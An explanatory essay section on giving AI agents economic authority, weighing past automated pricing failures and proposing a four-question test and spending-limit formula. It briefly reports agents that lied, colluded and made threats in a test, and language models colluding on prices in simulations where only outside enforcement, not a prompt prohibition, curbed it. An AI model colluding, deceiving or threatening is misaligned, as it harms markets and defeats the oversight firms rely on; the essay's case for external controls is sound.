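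### Three views of the old failures

Some of the old failures came from crude software and may pass as it improves, but people made some of the worst decisions. Knight's router had lost track of the shares it had already traded, Citigroup's order system replaced a missing price with −1, and the booksellers' rules didn't account for what a book was worth. A language model could plausibly flag all three errors, and the fall in loss-making contracts from 19.2% to almost none shows how fast one kind of error can disappear. Opendoor's chief executive, Kaz Nejatian, comes close to the view that better software will end such failures, since he blames his predecessors' wide spreads and expects faster, AI-assisted assessments to make narrow ones profitable. But Zillow's managers reportedly added money to the valuations, and people at Opendoor dismissed a fall in prices that some of its models had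 shown to be possible.

The opposite view is that the failures are structural and will grow as more firms delegate. Sellers will still know about defects, such as a leaking roof, that buyers don't, and competitors can buy the same better model. Buchak and colleagues estimate that iBuyers could handle only 20% of sales even with perfect technology. On prices, Keppo and colleagues quote a senior US Justice Department official who warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". The mechanisms are well supported, but the size of their effects in real markets is unknown because the evidence on language models comes almost entirely from simulations. Some structural limits can also change. For example, an agent that can ask for a photograph of the roof no longer faces the same information gap.

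Others argue that the right comparison is with human pricing, which is often worse. Garcia and colleagues estimate that software acting alone would have priced hotel rooms better than the managers did, and human groups formed price bubbles more often than some language models did. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs doubted that people could run the vending machine in Anthropic's office much better than its agent did. But he also warned, according to Inc. Russia, that after agents lied, colluded and made threats in a test, people will have to decide whether to trust them with much of the economy.

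Comparing agents with people is a fair response to anyone who expects an agent to be perfect, but it is a weaker argument for giving an agent powers that no employee has. A hotel manager who forgets to change a price for a month loses a little money every night, but can't make four million trades in 45 minutes. A useful comparison would give people and agents the same limits and include their worst month as well as their average one.

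These views conflict less than they seem to, because their proponents measure different things. The ordering agent at the start of this section could fit all of them. It makes a tenth as many errors per order as the old model and may well outperform the employee it replaced, but it can still lose 700 times as much before anyone checks. The proponents do disagree about whether firms will expand their agents' authority faster than the agents improve, and whether the remaining errors will hit many firms at once.

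### A test for widening a mandate

A firm can't settle that argument in general, but it can decide whether to give one agent more authority. It should be able to answer yes to four questions:

1. Can the firm reverse most of a bad decision, or resell what the agent bought?
2. Will an error become visible before the firm expands the agent's authority again?
3. Can something outside the agent's control stop it?
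4. Has the agent performed well after conditions changed?

The first two answers also suggest how much authority to give. In the worst case, everything the agent buys is a mistake until somebody notices. Then:

daily spending limit = loss the firm can bear / (days until someone notices × share it can't recover)

Suppose a chain of cafés can bear a loss of $9,000. It notices bad milk orders within two days and can cancel or return half of what it bought, so it could let the agent spend up to $9,000 a day on milk. If the agent also signs supply contracts that nobody can cancel, and the chain takes 90 days to notice a bad one, the limit for those contracts falls to $100 a day, which is so low that a person might as well sign them.

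An instruction doesn't count as a limit for the third question. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement reduced collusion between language models, but a prohibition in the prompt did not.

The fourth question is the easiest to overlook when an agent has a good record. A thousand orders without a serious error suggest a serious error rate below 0.3%, but only under similar conditions. In Visa's simulated market, the fastest learners' performance dropped most when customers' preferences changed. Before raising a limit, the café chain could run its agent in a simulation where a supplier fails, wholesale prices jump by 20%, or the other side has a stronger negotiating agent. The chain should then change one thing at a time. If it raises the budget, adds new suppliers and stops the evening review in the same week, it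 won't know which change caused the next loss.
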